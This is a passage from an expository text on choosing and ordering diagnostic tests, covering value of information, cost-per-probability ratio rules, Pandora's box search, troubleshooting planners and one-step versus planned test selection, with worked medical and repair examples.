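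Ahmed and Salow suggest a safer principle: people should make their action depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. This keeps every option they had and adds new ones, such as "treat only if the test is positive", so their best option can't get worse. Nobody has to learn the answer for this to work. For example, a laboratory that automatically runs a second test on every positive sample acts on the first result before any doctor sees it.

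### When to stop testing

Good's theorem implies that a doctor should make every free observation, but a doctor should do a test that has a price only if its value exceeds its cost. For a patient with a 10% probability of illness, the cheap test alone is worth any price below 40 and the conclusive test any price below 800. These values can't be added together, because a test's value depends on what the doctor already knows. For example, the cheap test is worth nothing after the conclusive test.

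To decide when to stop, the doctor has to compare acting now with every possible testing plan. A plan specifies which test to do first, what to do after each result, and when to stop and choose a treatment. Its net value is

expected value of the final action − expected value of the best action now − expected cost of the tests

Following a testing plan is better than acting now if the plan has a positive net value, so the doctor should stop testing when no remaining plan does. Money the doctor has already spent does not appear in the formula, because no plan can recover it.

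In the worked example, after a negative result on the cheap test, the conclusive test would be worth only 73 but cost 500, so the doctor should stop. After a positive result, the probability is 21%, just above the treatment threshold but well within the range where the conclusive test is worth more than it costs, so the doctor should continue.

The rule compares plans because a test that has no value by itself may still help the doctor decide whether to do another one. The rule also allows the doctor to stop testing while still uncertain. At an 80% probability of disease, one patient in five is healthy, but further testing would cost 500 per patient to avoid an average loss of 400.

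### Information per unit of cost

The full calculation soon becomes impractical. Iliad, a diagnostic program for internal medicine built at the University of Utah, covered 1,350 diseases and intermediate diagnoses and more than 6,300 findings. Comparing every plan would require searching an enormous tree of test sequences and valuing every correct and incorrect decision at the end. Researchers therefore use simpler scores, called quasi-utilities, in place of the value of information.

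In *Test Selection Measures* (1989), Glasziou and Hilden developed the information-to-cost ratio as an approximation to the full calculation. They also weighted diseases by importance, which partly addresses the complaint that entropy treats lung cancer and pneumonia alike.

Iliad used a ratio of this kind, dividing a measure of information by the hospital's charge for the test. It assigned arbitrary charges of $1 to a question and $2 to a physical examination finding. The original measure was the likelihood ratio of the more informative result, multiplied by the probability of the disease.

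The choice of measure can reverse the order of two tests. Guo gives the example of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Angiography, an X-ray of the artery using dye, has a sensitivity of 95%, a false positive rate of 1% and a charge of $1,500. Echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, has a sensitivity of 70%, a false positive rate of 3% and a charge of $390. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95 for angiography and 23.3 for echocardiography. Angiography has a slightly higher likelihood ratio per dollar, at 0.063 to 0.060. Dividing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by the charge instead puts echocardiography ahead by more than two to one.

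Taking logarithms doesn't change which test has the stronger positive result. It changes the order of the tests only because the program then divides by the charge. Ranking tests by the ratio of information to cost therefore requires a good reason for the scale used to measure information. The value of information meets this requirement because it measures the improvement in the patient's expected outcome.

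Even with a well-chosen scale, a ratio can favour a test that achieves very little. In the worked example, the cheap test removes five times as many bits per unit of cost, but the conclusive test has fifteen times the net value. If the doctor can do only one test, choosing by the ratio leads to the wrong one. The ratio is a better guide to which test to do first, because the doctor can still do the conclusive test afterwards. In some problems, ranking tests by a different ratio, cost divided by the probability of ending the search, gives the best possible order.

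Guo compared five measures of information for Iliad. Two were the likelihood ratio and its logarithm. The other three, which take the pre-test probability into account, were the change in the probability, the change in its logarithm, and a modified form of entropy. Entropy had to be modified because it is the same at 10% as at 90%, so a result that moved a patient from one to the other would appear to carry no information. Guo's version assigns that change about 1.06 bits, and it also counts a result that increases uncertainty as informative. In the worked example, using this version raises the cheap test's advantage in information per unit of cost from about 5:1 to nearly 15:1.

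In the first of three experiments, six physicians judged the program's suggestions at 18 points in the work-ups of three real patients with lung disease. The rating forms attributed the suggestions to medical students. The physicians preferred modified entropy and the change in probability to Iliad's original measure. A second experiment, with six more cases, again favoured modified entropy overall, but no measure did better than the original at choosing laboratory tests. The physicians also preferred suggestions that considered what a finding would reveal about all the possible diseases together, rather than one at a time.

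In the third experiment, Guo ran 20 versions of the program on 70 simulated cases based on real patient records. The table gives averages for the 44 cases that every version solved.

| Average per case | Three measures using pre-test probability | Two likelihood-ratio measures |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for all laboratory tests | $236 | $790 |
| Laboratory tests ordered | 2.64 | 3.21 |
| Questions and examination findings | 43.6 | 32.5 |

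The measures that used the pre-test probability led to slightly fewer tests, but most of the saving came from choosing cheaper ones, at an average of about $90 each instead of $246. Averaging over a test's possible results also saved money. Charges per case were $397 for versions that did this and $519 for versions that scored each test only by its more informative result, which can give a test a high score even when that result is very unlikely.

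The savings depend partly on the charge of only $1 for a question, which makes long interviews look almost free. A doctor's time costs more than that, but eleven extra questions and examination findings would have to cost about $50 each to cancel the difference in laboratory charges. A more serious limitation is that Guo did not compare any version with a full calculation of the value of information, and recommended that later researchers do so. Iliad also counted a case as solved once the probability of the patient's disease passed 95%, regardless of what was at stake. In the worked example, the conclusive test stops being worth its cost at 75%, so that rule would lead to unnecessary testing.

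## The ratio rule: dividing cost by the chance of ending the search

Suppose a machine has stopped working because exactly one of its parts is faulty. Each part has a test that shows for certain whether it is the faulty one, and the mechanic tests one part at a time until finding the fault. The cost of each test doesn't depend on its place in the order. Every order leads to the same diagnosis, so the mechanic only has to find the order with the lowest average total cost.

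A mechanic using the ratio rule divides the cost of each test by the probability that its part is faulty, and starts with the lowest result. A 10-minute test with a 50% chance of finding the fault has a ratio of 20, while a 2-minute test with a 5% chance has a ratio of 40, so the longer test should go first.

### Why the rule works

Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, which first appeared in 1988, prove the rule by swapping two neighbouring tests. Take any order in which test *j* comes immediately before test *k*. Let *P* be the probability that the search gets as far as this pair. The mechanic then pays for the first test of the pair for certain, but for the second only if the first finds nothing. The average cost of the pair is

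- *j* first: *P* × *c*ⱼ + (*P* − *p*ⱼ) × *c*ₖ
- *k* first: *P* × *c*ₖ + (*P* − *p*ₖ) × *c*ⱼ

The swap doesn't affect the cost of any other test. Earlier tests have already happened, and later ones happen only if both *j* and *k* find nothing, which is equally probable in either order. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *c*ⱼ × *p*ₖ − *c*ₖ × *p*ⱼ, so putting *j* first is cheaper exactly when

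*c*ⱼ ÷ *p*ⱼ < *c*ₖ ÷ *p*ₖ

If the tests are not ordered from lowest ratio to highest, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. Swapping that pair lowers the average cost, and repeated swaps produce the rule's order, so no other order can be cheaper. Tests with equal ratios can go in either order.

The proof assumes that the mechanic tests the last part even after finding all the others sound. Without that assumption, the rule can fail. If there are only two parts, for example, one test is enough to locate the fault, so the mechanic should choose the cheaper test whatever the probabilities.

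### Hidden objects and Pandora's boxes

The same rule gives the cheapest way to look for an object hidden in one of several boxes. According to a 1964 paper by David Matula, cited in *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the statistician David Blackwell already knew the best order. In 1975 Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane proved a similar result for searches where several boxes may hold prizes and finding one is enough. Kadane and Simon's report *Optimal Detection Search*, from the same year, covers both problems with a single theorem.

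In the problem with only one object, finding a box empty raises the probability of every other box by the same factor. If each box instead has its own independent chance of holding a prize, finding one empty doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. The ranking of the remaining boxes stays the same in both cases, so the searcher can fix the whole order in advance.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a more general problem, in which the boxes hold rewards of different sizes. Pandora pays to open each box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found. Weitzman assigns each box a reservation price *z*, which is the guaranteed reward that she would consider exactly as good as the chance to open the box. If opening a box reveals its contents at once, *z* satisfies

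cost of opening = average amount by which the reward exceeds *z*

where a reward below *z* counts as exceeding it by zero. Pandora should open the box with the highest *z* first, and stop when her best reward is higher than the *z* of every closed box.

This can put a less valuable box first. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. Research on one process costs 15 and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Research on another costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. After discounting for the delays, the first project is worth 55.5 by itself and the second only 19.7. Yet starting with the second is worth slightly more than starting with the first, 56.3 compared with 55.9, because a success would end the search and after a failure the company could still try the first.

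The ratio rule is the special case in which every box contains either the same reward *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing. The reservation price is then

*z* = *R* − *c* ÷ *p*

so the box with the highest reservation price is the one with the lowest ratio of cost to probability. The formula also gives Pandora a reason to stop, because a box is not worth opening if its ratio is greater than *R*.

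### An experiment with motorcycle mechanics

Kalagnanam and Henrion tried the rule on motorcycle engines. For each of five symptoms, they asked three mechanics in what order they would check the parts to find the fault as quickly as possible. One declined, saying he could find such faults by looking and listening but couldn't explain how. For the other two, the researchers compared each mechanic's order with the ratio rule's, using estimates of how long each check took and how likely each fault was.

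The table shows one mechanic's figures for an engine that idles poorly because of its carburettor.

| Possible fault | Minutes to check | Probability | Minutes ÷ probability | Mechanic's order | Ratio order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed setting | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

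The paper prints 206 instead of 286 for the two highest ratios, but this does not affect the order. Multiplying the time for each check by the probability that the search gets that far gives the average time:

- mechanic's order: 15 + 30 × 0.737 + 15 × 0.632 + 30 × 0.105 = 50 minutes
- ratio order: 15 + 15 × 0.474 + 30 × 0.211 + 30 × 0.105 = 32 minutes

Checking for an air leak before a clogged jet saves 14 minutes, most of the total time saved, because an air leak takes half as long to check for and is five times as likely.

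The next table shows how many minutes the ratio order saved for each of the five symptoms, out of the average time the mechanic's own order would take.

| Symptom | Saving for mechanic 1 | Saving for mechanic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Idles poorly | 0 of 8 | 18 of 50 |
| Starts but runs irregularly | 7 of 24 | 7 of 43 |
| Charging system fails | 0 of 13.5 | 0 of 7 |
| Won't start, no spark | 0.9 of 17.5 | 2 of 55 |
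| Won't start, has a spark | 9.5 of 18.5 | 1.3 of 26.5 |

Kalagnanam and Henrion report an average time saving of 14%, but in three of the ten comparisons the mechanic already had the best order, and in two the rule cut the time by more than a third.

Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated the average times from the same estimates they used to set the ratio order, so that order was bound to do at least as well as the mechanics' orders. Nobody timed the two orders on real motorcycles. The experiment therefore measures how far each mechanic's order was from the best one, assuming the estimates were right.

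To see how much errors in the estimates would matter, the researchers treated every time and probability as uncertain by some factor. A factor of 2, for example, meant a 70% chance that the true value lay between half and twice the estimate. The ratio order kept its advantage for factors up to about 2.5. But the two mechanics' estimates of the probabilities differed so much that they ranked the faults in different orders, so a test order that works well in one workshop may be a poor choice in the other. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest that the estimates differed because mechanics at dealerships see newer motorcycles than mechanics in ordinary garages do.

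They also wondered whether the mechanics were trying to save time. A mechanic who charges by the hour might earn more by testing in a slower order, as long as the customer doesn't find it unreasonable.

Mechanic 2 was surprised by the results but accepted the ratio orders once the researchers explained the reasoning. Although his average saving was larger, Mechanic 1 rejected them because he preferred to follow the causal path through the engine. His method would have an advantage if checking one part also helped to locate faults elsewhere. Under the experiment's assumption that each check applied to only one part, however, following the causal path took longer.

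### Two imperfect tests

The rule also works for tests that make mistakes, as long as it is clear which result ends the search. Böttcher and Felder consider patients who should have treatment only if two tests are both positive. The doctor can stop if the first test is negative. If test 1 is positive with probability *q*₁, starting with it costs an average of *c*₁ + *q*₁ × *c*₂. Comparing this with the cost of the opposite order shows that test 1 should go first when

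*c*₁ ÷ (1 − *q*₁) < *c*₂ ÷ (1 − *q*₂)

If treatment requires both tests to be positive, the first test should be the one with the lower ratio of cost to chance of a negative result. If one positive result is enough for treatment, the doctor can stop after a positive result, and test 1 should go first when *c*₁ ÷ *q*₁ < *c*₂ ÷ *q*₂, where *q* is the chance of a positive result. In both cases the order affects only the cost of testing, since the same patients receive treatment whichever test comes first.

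Böttcher and Felder apply this to two blood markers for prostate cancer, the ratio of free to total prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and a protein called human kallikrein 2 (hK2). The table uses the 26% cancer rate from the study that supplied the figures, and a cost of 1 for each test.

| Measure | Free-to-total PSA | hK2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91% | 51% |
| Specificity | 40% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 1.52 | 2.32 |
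| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Chance of a positive result | 68% | 30% |
| Cost per chance of a negative result | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Cost per chance of a positive result | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The likelihood ratios come from the paper's own table, because its text assigns them to the wrong tests.

If both tests must be positive, hK2 should go first. It is negative in 70% of men, so the men need an average of 1.30 tests, compared with 1.68 if PSA goes first. If one positive result is enough, PSA should go first, for an average of 1.32 tests instead of 1.70. Only a large difference in cost would change either order. When both tests must be positive, for example, hK2 should go first unless it costs more than 2.2 times as much as PSA.

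The best first test can therefore change with the probability of cancer. With a treatment threshold of 26%, Böttcher and Felder find that treating only if both tests are positive is best when the probability is between 12% and 27%. PSA alone is best from 27% to 44%, and treating if either test is positive is best from 44% to 63%. The first test should be hK2 for a man with a 20% probability of cancer and PSA for a man with a 50% probability.

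A large difference in cost can outweigh a difference in accuracy. For coronary artery disease, an exercise treadmill test costs $100 and a CT scan of the heart's arteries costs $394. The scan has higher sensitivity and specificity, but the treadmill test goes first if one positive result is enough to end the search and the probability of disease is 10%. Dividing each test's cost by its chance of a positive result gives $364 for the treadmill test and about $1,700 for the scan.

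In the worked example, dividing each test's cost by its chance of a negative result gives 37 for the cheap test and 556 for the conclusive one. If treatment requires two positive results, the cheap test should therefore go first. These ratios can't determine whether to require both, because they leave out the harm to the five ill patients in every 1,000 who test negative on the cheap test.

### Searching among several diseases

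A doctor who suspects several diseases may have a different imperfect test for each. The test for the right disease can miss it, and the tests for the wrong ones can give false positives that lead to further costs. Flores and colleagues use a version of the rule for this situation, which they credit to a 2008 paper by Kress, Lin and Szechtman. The doctor should start with the disease that has the lowest value of

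(*c* + *f* × *C*) ÷ (*s* × *p*)

where *c* is the cost of the test, *s* its sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. *C* is the cost of the further tests needed to identify a false positive, and *p* is the probability of the disease.

Suppose disease A has a probability of 30% and a test that costs 50, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. Disease B has a probability of 20% and a test that costs 100, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. If we ignore test errors, the ratio of cost to probability is 167 for A and 500 for B, so A comes first. If we account for errors and each false positive costs another 500, the ratios become 741 for A and 579 for B, so the doctor should test for B first.

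A test that misses some cases may also be worth repeating. Ross, in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, describes the hidden-object problem in which a search can overlook the object, and credits Blackwell with the solution. Suppose the motorcycle mechanic's check for air leaks finds only 60% of them, and each repeat has the same independent chance of finding a leak that is there. The first check has a 32% chance of finding the fault, and a ratio of 47. The second has a 13% chance, because it can succeed only if the first check missed a leak, and its ratio is 119. The mechanic should check for a leak, then the idle speed, then for a leak again before moving on to the jet.

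Flores and colleagues use the basic rule to judge programs that estimate disease probabilities from medical images. Researchers often score these programs by log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the true disease, or by accuracy, which depends only on whether the program ranked the true disease first. Both scores can miss differences that affect the cost of a search. In this invented example, every test costs the same.

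| Program | True disease | First wrong disease | Second wrong disease | Third wrong disease | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 34% | 1% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 68% | 1% | 1% | 2 |

The two programs have the same log loss, and neither ranked the true disease first. But a doctor would test for two wrong diseases before the right one if they relied on program A, and only one wrong disease if they relied on program B.

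The score that Flores and colleagues propose, Pandora's Regret, measures the average cost of testing for wrong diseases. It assumes that the cost of each test is a random number, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. Let *r* be the probability given to the true disease divided by the probability given to a wrong one. That wrong disease adds, on average, *L*(*r*) ÷ 3 times the cost of an average test, where

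- *L*(*r*) = 3 − 2*r* if *r* is 1 or less
- *L*(*r*) = 1 ÷ *r*² if *r* is more than 1

Adding this up for all the wrong diseases gives an extra cost of 84% for program A and 71% for program B, compared with going straight to the right test. Pandora's Regret is this total divided by the number of wrong diseases. A program gets its best average score by giving the true probabilities.

Flores and colleagues tested Pandora's Regret on 597 image-reading models, using pictures of seven types of skin lesion and scans of four retinal conditions. They simulated searches in the ratio order, using US medical prices and assuming perfect tests. They then ranked the models by the cost of the searches and checked how well Pandora's Regret and log loss each reproduced that ranking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Pandora's Regret reached 0.86 for skin and 0.90 for retinas, slightly better than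 log loss at 0.84 and 0.88. The difference was much larger when the researchers deliberately distorted the models' confidence. Pandora's Regret then reached 0.82 for skin and 0.87 for retinas, compared with 0.65 and 0.71 for log loss. The new score may therefore be most useful for models whose probabilities are badly wrong.

A more serious limitation is that the ratio rule minimizes the cost of searching but does not account for the harm caused by delay. The work-up for a suspected melanoma costs $384 and the one for an ordinary mole costs $75, so the rule puts melanoma first only if it is more than five times as probable as a mole. The rule works for diseases only if delay is equally harmful whichever one the patient has, and delay is clearly more harmful with melanoma.

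### Where the rule fails

*Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) lists three assumptions behind the rule when it is used for repairs: exactly one part is faulty, the cost of each repair doesn't depend on the others, and the mechanic checks only whether the machine works between repairs.

The rule can go wrong when a test provides information about several parts. Suppose a 2-minute check could tell the motorcycle mechanic whether the fault was in either the air leak or the idle speed, or in either the jet or the pump. The ratio rule would never choose this check because it can't end the search, but doing it first would cut the average time from 32 minutes to 27. Weitzman noticed the same problem with Pandora's boxes. If the rewards are correlated, opening one box also provides information about others, but he thought it would be difficult to turn this into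 a simple rule.

Tests that duplicate each other cause a similar problem. Suppose a patient needs three positive results before treatment, and each test is negative half the time. Tests A and B cost 10 each and always agree, while test C costs 12 and is independent of them. The ratios are 20, 20 and 24, so the rule gives the order A, B, C, with an average cost of 21. But if A is positive, B will be too, so B can't end the search. Doing C second lowers the average cost to 18.5, and leaving out B lowers it to 16. With only two tests, correlation does not affect the order, because whether the second test is needed depends only on the result of the first.

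Shared costs can also change the order, as they did for the mechanic who saved money by opening a cover once for two repairs.

Sometimes one test has to come before another. Kadane and Simon deal with this by treating a run of tests as a single test. They divide the total cost of each possible opening run by its total probability of success, and start with the run that has the lowest ratio. Suppose the motorcycle mechanic could check for an air leak only after checking the jet. Together these checks take 45 minutes and have a 63% chance of finding the fault, a ratio of 71. The mechanic now checks the idle speed first, because its ratio is 57, followed by the jet, the air leak and the pump.

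Mechanic 2 gave exactly this order, so his 50-minute order would have been the best possible if the researchers had missed a constraint of this kind. Kalagnanam and Henrion checked for this by showing both mechanics the ratio orders, and both agreed that the orders were feasible.

If several parts may be faulty at once, replacing one of them might not get the machine working. The rule then divides by the chance that the machine will work after the repair, which can change after every step. Heckerman and colleagues recalculate the ratios each time, but this only approximates the best order, which is too hard to compute for most machines.

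### Repairs that double as tests

Replacing a part and then trying the machine is both a repair and a test. If the machine works, the search is over, and if it doesn't, the fault is probably somewhere else. The ratio rule still applies, using the cost of the repair instead of the cost of the test.

It may be cheaper to inspect a part before replacing it. The expected cost is then

cost of inspection + probability that the part is faulty × cost of repair

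If a part has a 10% chance of being faulty and costs 200 to replace, an inspection that costs 10 lowers the expected cost from 200 to 30. The ratio falls from 2,000 to 300, which could move the part much higher on the list.

Heckerman and colleagues built a planner on this principle. At each step it chooses the part with the best ratio, unless another observation, such as whether the car's lights work, would lower the expected cost of the remaining repairs by more than the observation costs. After a repair, the planner discards earlier observations that the repair could have changed. For example, after a mechanic fills the fuel tank, the earlier gauge reading is out of date.

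The researchers simulated 1,000 cars that wouldn't start and compared three ways of choosing the next step.

| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Planner using ratios and observations | $154 |
| Parts with the cheapest inspections first | $298 |
| Random order | $457 |

Repairing the cars would have cost $127 on average if the mechanic had known the fault from the start. Following the planner cost $27 more than that, and starting with the cheapest inspections cost $171 more. This is good evidence that cost alone is a poor basis for ordering inspections. However, the planner had an advantage because it used the same probabilities that generated the simulated faults. The cheapest-first method also didn't use the results of observations such as the lights, so its extra cost may not have come entirely from ignoring the probabilities.

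The planner can also call in a specialist who is certain to fix the machine. It does so when the specialist's cost is lower than the ratio of every remaining repair, which can be too early. Suppose the motorcycle mechanic has ruled out the air leak and the idle speed, leaving the jet and the pump equally probable, and any repair takes no extra time. Each check takes 30 minutes and has a 50% chance of success, so each has a ratio of 60. The planner would call a specialist who costs the equivalent of 50 minutes, even though checking the jet and then, if necessary, the pump takes an average of only 45 minutes. If the jet is sound, the pump must be at fault and its ratio drops to 30, but the planner does not take this into account when it decides whether to call.

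## Choosing one test at a time or planning several ahead

One-step selection means choosing the next test as if no other test could follow it. It needs little calculation, and a doctor can repeat it after every result. But it misjudges tests whose main use is to guide later ones.

### Starting too big and stopping too soon

In the worked example, the conclusive test has a net value of 300 and the cheap test only 20, so one-step selection starts with the conclusive test. But starting with the cheap test, and doing the conclusive test only after a positive result, has a net value of 512.5. One-step selection misses this plan because it counts only the cheap test's value as a guide to treatment, which is small, and leaves out its main benefit, which is sparing 545 in every 1,000 patients the conclusive test.

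Dividing value by cost gives the right first test here, but partly by luck. The cheap test is worth 40 and costs 20, a ratio of 2.0, while the conclusive test is worth 800 and costs 500, a ratio of 1.6. If the cheap test's specificity were 59% instead of 60%, its value would fall to 22 and its ratio to 1.1, so choosing by ratio would put the conclusive test first. Starting with the cheap test would still be much better, with a net value of 508.

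The ratio can also favour a test that is a waste of money. Suppose a different test costs 20 and is positive in 20% of patients. The probability of illness is 22% after a positive result and 7% after a negative one. By itself this test is worth 40, so it has the same ratio as the cheap test. But the conclusive test is worth its cost at any probability between 6.25% and 75%, so the doctor should do it whichever result comes back, and the 20 spent on the first test is wasted. A test is useful only if its result could change the doctor's next step, and neither its value by itself nor its ratio measures that.

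One-step selection can also stop too soon. A three-phase motor, a common industrial type with three live wires, runs backwards if someone has swapped two of the wires. A swap at the switchboard and another at the motor cancel out. Suppose there is an independent 50% chance of a swap at each end, and running the motor backwards would cause 1,000 in damage. The electrician can start the motor as it is or swap two wires first, and can inspect either end for 50. Inspecting one end leaves the chance of running backwards at 50%, whatever the electrician finds, so neither inspection has value by itself. One-step selection would therefore skip both, even though inspecting both ends would cost 100 and save an expected 500 by showing whether to swap the wires.

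### Working backwards through a decision tree

The full solution is to compare whole plans with a decision tree. The tree alternates between points where the doctor chooses a test or a diagnosis and points where chance determines the result. The calculation starts at the ends of the branches and works back. For each test, it adds the test's cost to the average of the costs that follow its possible results. At each choice, it keeps the cheapest option.

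Bayer-Zubek (2004), in *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search*, gives a small plan for diagnosing diabetes. Measuring a patient's body mass index (BMI) costs 1. Half the patients have a small BMI, and the doctor declares them healthy. This is wrong 10% of the time, at a cost of 100 per error. The other half have an insulin test, which costs 22.78. After one insulin result, which 80% of them get, the doctor diagnoses diabetes and is wrong 30% of the time, at a cost of 80. After the other result, the doctor declares them healthy and is wrong 20% of the time, at a cost of 100. Working backwards, the expected costs are

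- after the insulin test: 0.8 × 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 23.20
- before the insulin test: 22.78 + 23.20 = 45.98
- at the start: 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 45.98 = 28.99

This is the cost of one particular plan. To find the best plan, the doctor also has to compare each test with stopping. Of the patients with a large BMI, 60% have diabetes, so diagnosing diabetes in them all without an insulin test would cost 0.4 × 80 = 32. That is less than the 45.98 with the test, so the doctor should leave it out, which lowers the cost of the whole plan from 28.99 to 22.

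The difficulty is the size of the tree. With *n* tests, each with two possible results, the number of choice points after *k* tests is

2ᵏ × *n*! ÷ (*n* − *k*)!

With ten tests to choose from, there are 20 choice points after one test, 5,760 after three and 967,680 after five, according to Gorry's thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967). With 20 tests, there would be about 60 million after five.

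Much of this is duplication, because the same results in a different order usually leave the doctor with the same knowledge. Merging the duplicates leaves one choice point for each way of marking every test as positive, negative or not yet done, or 3ⁿ choice points for n tests. That is only 59,049 for ten tests, but 3.5 billion for 20 and nearly two quadrillion for 32.

### Gorry's program

Gorry's program, which ran on a 1967 computer, chose which of 32 tests for bone tumours to ask for. Earlier programs for the same diseases needed all the findings in advance. To keep the decision tree small, Gorry's program limited how many tests ahead it looked and how many tests it considered at each point.

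With limited depth, the program has to assign a value to situations where the diagnosis is still uncertain. Gorry's program calculated this value as if the doctor would stop there and make the best available diagnosis, although Gorry recognized that this was usually untrue. To limit breadth, the program considered only tests relevant to the more probable diseases. Gorry saw a danger in this too, because a doctor might skip a chest X-ray when tuberculosis seems unlikely, even though the result would have made it very likely.

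He tried the program, set to look only one test ahead, on real cases of bone tumours and of congenital heart disease. In each case he first supplied the results of some basic tests, such as the patient's age and the location of the tumour, and the program then chose the remaining tests.

| | Bone tumours | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 9 | 35 |
| Real cases | 12 | 9 |
| Average number of tests with every result supplied | 30 | 33 |
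| Average number of tests when the program chose | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Cases with the same diagnosis either way | 12 | 9 |
| Correct diagnoses | 10 | 3 |

The thesis gives slightly different figures in different places for the average number of tests used in the tumour cases, but all are roughly half the full number. The program did poorly on the heart cases, but it made the same six errors when it had every test result, so stopping early did not cause them.

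The saving on tumours was mostly theoretical, because nearly all the "tests" were features of a single X-ray image. Gorry acknowledged that once someone has taken the X-ray, checking another feature costs almost nothing.

The program probably also stopped too early. Gorry set the cost of each test at 1 and the cost of a wrong diagnosis at 100,000. When the program stopped, the tumour it ranked as most likely had an average probability of 80%, so the expected loss from misdiagnosis was about 20,000. All the remaining tests together would have cost about 13. The program stopped because no single test was expected to reduce the loss by more than the test's cost. A program that planned several tests ahead would almost certainly have continued, though in these twelve cases the remaining tests would not have changed the diagnosis.

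In another experiment it did. Gorry set a much higher penalty for missing one tumour, chondrosarcoma, than for missing any other, and simulated seven patients. The program diagnosed chondrosarcoma in all seven, although only two had it. In one case it did so when the probability of chondrosarcoma was 1% and that of another tumour was 88%. Because of this penalty, chondrosarcoma was the safest guess, and only a series of tests could have made another diagnosis safe enough. Gorry pointed out that the program never evaluated a series because it calculated only one test ahead.

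Gorry also tried a shortcut in which the program set aside any test that was not currently worth its cost and reconsidered it only after running out of better ones. This cut the number of choice points the program examined by about 40%. But the program then used more tests on the heart patients, averaging 7 after the basic ones instead of 5.8, and reached a worse diagnosis in one of the tumour cases. Gorry compared the program with this shortcut to a diagnostician who seizes on a first impression and is reluctant to give it up.

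### What theory can guarantee

In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the decision tree with the lowest average number of tests is NP-complete, even when every test gives a yes-or-no answer without error. No known method can therefore find the best tree quickly for every large set of tests, so some shortcut is hard to avoid.

One-step selection has a guarantee if tests have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, defined this precisely as the condition that a test's expected benefit never increases as other results come in, whatever those results are. Under this condition, repeatedly choosing the test with the highest expected benefit per unit of cost is guaranteed to come within a certain factor of the best plan.

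The size of that factor took over a decade to work out. Let *Q* be the total benefit needed to finish the search, counted in whole units. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), Golovin and Krause first claimed a factor of 1 + ln *Q*, then replaced it in 2017 with the square of that number. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) proved a factor of

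4 × (1 + ln *Q*)

This factor is the best possible, apart from the 4. Set cover is a special case of the problem, and no fast method for set cover can guarantee a factor below ln *Q* unless P = NP.

The guarantee is loose for small problems. Suppose a machine has one of nine equally likely faults, and each test rules out some of them for certain. The mechanic has to rule out eight, so *Q* is 8 and the factor is about 12. One-step selection will rarely do nearly that badly, but the theorem does not exclude it.

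The condition also fails in many of the cases where choosing one test at a time goes wrong. Inspecting the second end of the motor is worth nothing at first but 500 after the electrician has inspected the other end, so its returns increase. In the worked example, a positive result on the cheap test likewise raises the value of the conclusive test from 800 to about 1,580. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the value of information in these cases. It applies more naturally to measures such as the number of faults ruled out, and to searches that continue until they reach a fixed goal, unlike that of a doctor who may stop early and accept some risk.

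### A comparison on five sets of patients

The theory leaves open how much planning ahead improves on one-step selection with real data. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2005) compared seven methods on five sets of medical records. Three were one-step rules. The other four used a systematic search that works backwards through the tree but skips any test whose cost, even on an optimistic estimate, exceeds that of an alternative.

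They randomly split each set of patients 20 times, using two thirds to build the plans and one third to measure their costs. They repeated this at five levels of misdiagnosis cost. A method scored one point for each comparison in which its plan was significantly cheaper than another method's, and half a point for a tie.

| Records | Patients | Tests | Method with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
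| Liver disorders | 345 | 5 | Systematic search, stopped early |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | One-step value of information |
| Heart disease | 297 | 13 | Systematic search with pruning |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | One-step information per unit of cost |
| Heart scans | 267 | 22 | One-step value of information |

One-step methods came first on three of the five sets. But one-step value of information, which was best on two, was worst on two others, heart disease and breast cancer. Only systematic search with pruning scored above the break-even 300 points out of 600 on every set, and it was always among the top three, so the main advantage of planning ahead was reliability. Many of the differences in cost were not statistically significant.

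The probabilities came from only a few hundred patients, which is why planning ahead did not win more often. The more plans a search examines, the more likely it is to find one that works well for those patients by chance and does badly on new ones. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich reduced this problem by adding one imaginary patient for each possible result, so that no result had a probability of zero, and by pruning any branch without the potential to clearly improve on the best complete plan found so far. Adding imaginary patients improved all seven methods on all five sets.

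The systematic searches sometimes took thousands of times as long as the one-step rules, but always less than 1,000 seconds. Small data sets also helped keep the searches short, since most combinations of results never occurred in them. Computing time is no longer a good reason to look only one test ahead for a problem of this size. It is still a good reason when there are hundreds of possible tests, and Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich recommend one-step value of information when a full search is impractical.

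### Learning from records with gaps

All these plans came from data on patients who had every test. Ordinary hospital records are much more plentiful, but they have gaps because doctors skip tests that seem unnecessary. Patients who have a given test therefore differ from those who don't.

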